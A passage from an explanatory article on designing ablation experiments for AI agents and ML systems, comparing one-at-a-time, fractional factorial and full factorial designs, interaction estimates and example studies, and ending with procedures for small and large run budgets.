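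Whatever the search method, the winning system needs another test on fresh data, alongside the system it would replace. Repeating the original test with new random seeds reduces noise from training or sampling, but the developer could still have chosen a system that happens to suit that test's questions. Sengupta used the same validation text for preliminary tuning and the final comparison, and therefore calls the results development results.

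### How much each part contributes

Running every combination is the most dependable way to measure contributions, and for three components it takes only eight runs. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) uses this design to test three components of an agent that translates mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean: a specialised translation model, feedback from Lean's compiler, and search. For the combination with no tools, the paper reuses an earlier result in which the model answered in one go, on the grounds that an agent loop without tools is equivalent. That is plausible, but if the loop itself helps, some of its benefit will appear as a benefit of the tools.

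An experiment that runs every combination only once can't measure random error. *Chapter 4 Factorial experiments*, from a set of university lecture notes, gives an example with 16 combinations and 16 results. Fitting an average for each combination uses all the data, leaving none to estimate the error. Repeated runs solve this, and they can be spread across different combinations. Sengupta pooled five runs of one combination with two runs of each of the other fifteen.

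Testing whether each component matters is also easier than ranking the components by importance. In *YouRA* (2026), researchers removed four components of an AI research agent one at a time, using three models on ten tasks. Each removal lowered the score by a statistically significant amount. But none of the differences between these losses was significant, so the researchers declined to rank the components.

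### A cheap design that reverses a sign

The last row of the earlier table comes from a half fraction, a balanced selection of half the combinations. Each component is on in two of the four runs and off in the other two. The runs with the fact-checker (C and ABC) average 40 and the runs without it (A and B) average 50, which gives an effect of −10.

The fact-checker is on when search and the encyclopedia are both on or both off, and it is off when only one of them is on. Comparing scores with the fact-checker on and off therefore measures its main effect plus the interaction contrast for search and the encyclopedia, which is the average score when those two are in the same state minus the average when they differ. In the full experiment, the main effect is 7.5 and the interaction contrast is −17.5, which sum to −10.

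Repeating the same four runs would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A developer who followed that answer would build an untested agent with search and the encyclopedia, which scores 50. Picking the best of the four tested agents would have given 60. Testing several components together is therefore not always safer than testing them one at a time.

One extra run, AB, is enough to prevent this mistake. AB scores 10 points less than ABC, so the fact-checker helps when both sources are present. To separate the two effects completely, the developer has to run the other half of the combinations: none, AB, AC and BC. In that half, the effect of C appears to be 60 − 35 = +25, because the interaction enters with the opposite sign.

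main effect of C = (−10 + 25)/2 = 7.5

interaction contrast of A and B = (−10 − 25)/2 = −17.5

The same method works for larger designs, but it doubles the number of runs. Sengupta suggests either running the complementary selection or adding a few combinations chosen to test the effects still in doubt.

### Resolution III, IV and V

Statisticians classify these designs by resolution. In the notation from Sengupta's experiment, the half fraction is I = ABC. The expression ABC has three letters, so the design has resolution III. When a design has several such expressions, the shortest one determines the resolution. The table shows the simplest effects that can be mixed up with each other.

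| Resolution | A main effect can be mixed with | A two-way interaction can be mixed with |
|---|---|---|
| III | Two-way interactions | Main effects |
| IV | Three-way interactions | Other two-way interactions |
| V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions |

A resolution III design is safe only if two-way interactions are negligible, and someone worried about interactions can't assume that. A resolution IV design keeps two-way interactions from biasing the estimates of main effects, but it can't always show which pair of components is interacting. A resolution V design can distinguish the pairs' interactions from one another if interactions among three or more components are negligible. Sengupta's design had resolution V, and it still mispredicted the plain baseline.

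Sometimes a design can have a higher resolution without needing more runs. *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs*, from the same lecture notes, describes an experiment on five settings in the manufacture of springs. The engineers chose 16 of the 32 combinations using I = BCDE, which has resolution IV. I = ABCDE would have given resolution V, also with 16 runs. The engineers' choice could still make sense if they expected setting A to matter most, because it mixes A's two-way interactions only with four-way ones. An agent developer who expects most interactions to involve the search tool could use the same design, with the search tool as setting A.

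With six components, testing half of the combinations gives a resolution VI design. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* used such a design to test six changes to audit reports, with 32 of the 64 possible combinations. In this design, two-way interactions are mixed only with four-way ones, which the researchers assumed were negligible.

### How precise are interaction estimates?

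In a balanced experiment with two settings per component, interactions are estimated as precisely as main effects. Each estimate is the average of half the runs minus the average of the other half, and only the way the runs are sorted changes. If each of n runs has random error with variance σ², both kinds of estimate have variance

σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, gives a well-known rule that seems to contradict this because it measures the interaction differently and assumes it is smaller than the main effect. Gelman uses the full interaction, which is one component's effect when the other is on minus its effect when the other is off. This is twice the contrast, so its standard error is also twice as large. Gelman also assumes that the full interaction is half the size of the main effect.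 Its ratio of effect to error is therefore a quarter of the main effect's, and making up for this takes 4² = 16 times as much data. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10 percent chance of detecting the interaction, and the estimates that did reach detection would average more than three times the true size.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, as Gelman stresses. If a treatment works in one group and does nothing in the other, estimating the main effect and the interaction takes equal amounts of data. Search and the encyclopedia fit this case because search helps only when the encyclopedia is absent. In the original two-part example, search has a main effect of 15 and an interaction contrast of −15.

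The interactions that matter most to a developer are therefore easier to find than small ones. A second component can reverse the effect of the first only if the interaction contrast is larger than the first's main effect, so an experiment precise enough to detect the main effect should usually detect a reversal too. Small interactions between useful components need far more data to detect, but rarely change which components to keep.

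### Eight of sixteen combinations

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, applied a resolution IV design to an agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. They started with Claude Code, a coding agent, running the DeepSeek V4 Flash model, and could add four components:

- retrieval, a search by meaning over the simulator's documentation and examples
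- a stop check, which sends the agent back to work if its files fail validation
- a validator, which the agent can call at any time
- memory, a short sheet of common terms and patterns that is always in the prompt

The team rejected one-at-a-time ablation because it could miss two components that help only when combined. Instead, they ran the eight combinations with an even number of components. For GEOS, a simulator of underground processes, they ran each combination three times on 17 tasks and scored the files from 0 to 1 by their similarity to correct ones. They also ran each combination once on two other simulators, OpenFOAM for fluid flow and LAMMPS for molecules. The table shows the published main effects with DeepSeek.

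| Component | GEOS (0 to 1) | OpenFOAM (0 to 1) | LAMMPS (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | −0.037 | +0.005 | +1.55 |
| Stop check | −0.008 | +0.168 | +0.91 |
| Validator | +0.011 | +0.007 | +0.83 |
| Memory | +0.008 | −0.007 | +2.13 |

On GEOS, the spread between repeated runs implies a standard error of about 0.009 for each effect, so only retrieval's effect is clearly different from zero. All four combinations with retrieval scored lower than all four without it. But the design can't settle the question the team used to justify it. Its defining relation is I = RSXM (R for retrieval, S for the stop check, X for the validator and M for memory), so the interaction between retrieval and the stop check is aliased with the one between the validator and memory. Their combined contrast is about −0.010, and no reanalysis of these eight combinations could divide it between the two pairs.

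The OpenFOAM result is much clearer. Every combination with the stop check scored at least 0.835, and every one without it scored at most 0.697. Ho and colleagues attribute the gain to the check preventing missing files. But every combination, including the plain agent with none of the four components, produced all the required files on all 30 tasks, so the gain must have come from what was in the files. The experiment gives good evidence that the stop check mattered in this setting, but it doesn't support their explanation of how.

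For LAMMPS, the team ran only six combinations per model, so the design was no longer balanced. Five of the six included memory, always with at least one other component, and the sixth was the plain agent. Memory's effect of +2.13 is the average of those five minus the plain agent's score, so it includes whatever the other components contributed. The stop check's +0.91 has a similar problem. Only two combinations differ in the stop check alone, and adding it lowered the score from 6.89 to 6.67. That drop doesn't support the published gain, though with nine tasks and one run it isn't evidence of harm either.

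The team also kept ten harder GEOS tasks for a final test. They tried three combinations on these, including one from outside the original eight.

| Components | 17 tasks used for selection | 10 fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.720 |
| Validator, memory | 0.921 | 0.768 |
| Stop check, validator | 0.917 | 0.781 |
| Stop check, validator, memory | 0.911 | 0.783 |

The three combinations finished in the opposite order on the fresh tasks, although the differences were small. All three beat the plain agent there, mostly because of large gains on two tasks. The team added an automatic scan for leaks between the two sets of tasks after an earlier version of the memory sheet leaked file names from 13 of the 17 selection tasks.

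### Which parts back up one another

Removing either search or the encyclopedia alone, as in a leave-one-out test, doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. Testing every pair of ten components takes 45 joint removals and can still miss this kind of overlap. If the agent had a third interchangeable source, removing any two would still leave the score unchanged. It is therefore better to start by removing everything that could plausibly do the same job, then put parts back to see which ones restore the score.

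If a researcher already knows one important part, it is more efficient to look for parts whose effect grows once that part is removed, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When search is missing, the effect of removing the encyclopedia grows from 0 to 40 points, while the effect of removing the fact-checker stays at 10, so the encyclopedia is the backup for search. Testing every other part with and without the known one takes 2k runs for k parts, or 20 runs for ten parts.

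Graded interventions, like the dose experiments on language models, can then show how the backup's contribution changes as failures become more frequent. A developer could make an agent's search tool fail on a quarter, half or all of its calls and measure the encyclopedia's contribution at each level. This would show whether the encyclopedia helps with occasional failures or only when search has stopped working. Some training ingredients can also be varied by degree, such as the share of data from one source, but others can only be present or absent.

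### Whether a result transfers

Researchers can treat the model, task or scale as one more component of the experiment. Repeating the whole design under a second condition doubles the number of runs, so they often have to choose which results to carry over from the first.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) studies systems that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. The systems had eight stages with two to five options each, giving 30,720 combinations. The team estimated that testing them all would have cost more than $600,000 in model fees alone. They planned 242 runs using a D-optimal design, in which an algorithm selects the runs that should estimate the chosen effects most precisely.

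The team completed 167 runs. Twelve others timed out, and the team dropped 63 more because a separate ablation had found no retrieval benefit from one option, an index based on a graph of entities. That decision relied on a one-at-a-time result, the kind of result the experiment was meant to test. Estimating all the two-way interactions together required fitting 232 coefficients, which is impossible with 167 runs. An efficient design needs some spare runs or a plan for handling failed ones.

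Levy and colleagues compared predicted gains with measured ones. Three changes that each improved retrieval were predicted to raise its score by 47 percent together, but a full system containing all three raised it by only 17 percent. That system also differed in other ways, so the shortfall doesn't reflect only how the three changes interact. For faithfulness, which is how well the documents support the answer, the predicted gain was 28 percent and the best full system gained 32 percent.

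The team had also specified in advance that interactions should explain at least 20 percent of the variance in faithfulness, and they report that interactions fell short of this. They then ran all 20 combinations of the two stages that seemed to interact. They found an interaction (p = 0.007), but it was small. This is a good use of follow-up runs because the small, complete experiment checked an interaction that the broad, incomplete one had suggested.

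To test whether results carry over to larger collections, researchers compared only four complete systems as the collection grew from about 5,000 documents to 200,000. One system retrieved best with up to 15,000 documents. Another did best from 25,000 onwards, and at 200,000 it scored 13.7 percent higher than the first. Testing four systems at six sizes required 24 combinations, far fewer than repeating the main experiment at each size. This design can show that the best system changes with collection size, but not which component is responsible.

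*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests one component, the Canon layer, in many systems. Canon layers mix information between neighbouring tokens. The researchers trained 64 models of three sizes, comparing several architectures with and without these layers. They tuned every model, including those with older architectures, because an old architecture with a poor learning rate makes any replacement look better. They warn that architectural differences can almost disappear in carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters, so a small experiment may not show which design is better at larger scale.

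The number of conditions matters as well as the number of runs. In their analysis of agent benchmarks, for example, Hardy and colleagues found that extra tasks can't make up for having too few scaffolds.

### The designs compared

The run counts below include one run of each combination and no repeats. For the fractional designs, each count is for the smallest standard selection of combinations with the given resolution.

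| Purpose | Design | Runs for 5 parts | Runs for 10 parts | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a better system | Adaptive one-at-a-time | 6 | 11 | Early decisions stay right | Misses parts that help only together |
| Detect that a part interacts | Add-one-in and leave-one-out | 12 | 22 | Interactions don't cancel | Doesn't identify the partner |
| Screen many parts | Resolution III | 8 | 16 | No large two-way interactions | Reverses a sign |
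| Measure main effects | Resolution IV | 16 | 32 | No large three-way interactions | Can't tell which pair interacts |
| Measure pairs as well | Resolution V | 16 | 128 | No large three-way interactions | Mistakes a three-way interaction for a pair |
| Measure every interaction | Full factorial | 32 | 1,024 | Conditions stay the same between runs | Costs too much |
| Find backups for a known part | Remove it, then retest the others | 10 | 20 | The known part is the right one | Opposite interactions cancel |
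| Check transfer | Rerun leading systems elsewhere | 2 or more per condition | 2 or more per condition | The conditions are typical | The best system was not a candidate |

For five components, a resolution V design needs no more runs than a resolution IV design, so there is little reason to choose the weaker one. For ten components, it needs four times as many. A developer with ten components may do better to test one component at a time in both directions first, then run a fuller experiment on the few that seem to interact.

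### A procedure for a small budget

Suppose a developer has six components and can do about 20 runs. The developer should set some tasks aside before starting and use the others as follows.

1. Run the full system three times and the bare system three times. If the bare system can't do the task at all, as with an agent that has no way to submit an answer, use the smallest system that can.
2. Add each component to the bare system and remove each one from the full system, which takes 12 runs.
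3. For each component, compare the gain from adding it with the loss from removing it. A large difference means that it interacts with something.
4. Use the last two runs to remove suspicious components together, starting with those that help the bare system but seem useless in the full one.
5. Test the chosen system against the current one on the tasks set aside, with repeats if possible.

The repeats in the first step make every later comparison more precise. Comparing a single run with an average of three has an error variance of 1.33σ², compared with 2σ² for two single runs. The difference in the third step combines two such comparisons, so its standard error is about 1.6σ. If identical runs typically vary by 2 points, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be noise.

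In the three-part example, this procedure gives differences of −30 for search, −30 for the encyclopedia and +10 for the fact-checker. Removing both sources together then shows that the agent needs at least one of them. The adaptive method is the better choice for a developer who can do only seven runs.

### A procedure for a large budget

With about 100 runs, researchers can do a much stronger experiment on the same six components. Before the first run, they should write down the scale for measuring interactions, the smallest difference that would matter, and the interactions they expect.

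1. Run the 32 combinations with an even number of components, twice each with different random seeds. This is the resolution VI half fraction, and it includes both the bare system and the full one.
2. Estimate the main effects and two-way interactions, and use the repeats to estimate the noise.
3. Use those estimates to predict the scores of the 12 systems with exactly one component or exactly five. Then run these systems, none of which is in the half fraction.
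4. If the predictions miss by more than the noise allows, look for larger interactions. Running all eight combinations of three suspected components, with the others held fixed, will often be enough.
5. Take the current system and the two best candidates to fresh tasks, and to at least one other model or scale.

The first and third steps take 76 runs, which leaves about 24 for the last two. The third step is easy to leave out, but it tests the assumption the fractional design depends on and supplies the add-one-in and leave-one-out results that most readers of an ablation table expect.

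This procedure can't be applied directly to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small because there are far too many combinations to test. Researchers can first sort the heads into a few groups, such as the name-movers and their backups, and treat each group as one component. This assumes that the heads have been grouped correctly. A group that mixes heads with opposite effects can look unimportant, and heads left outside every group can still compensate.
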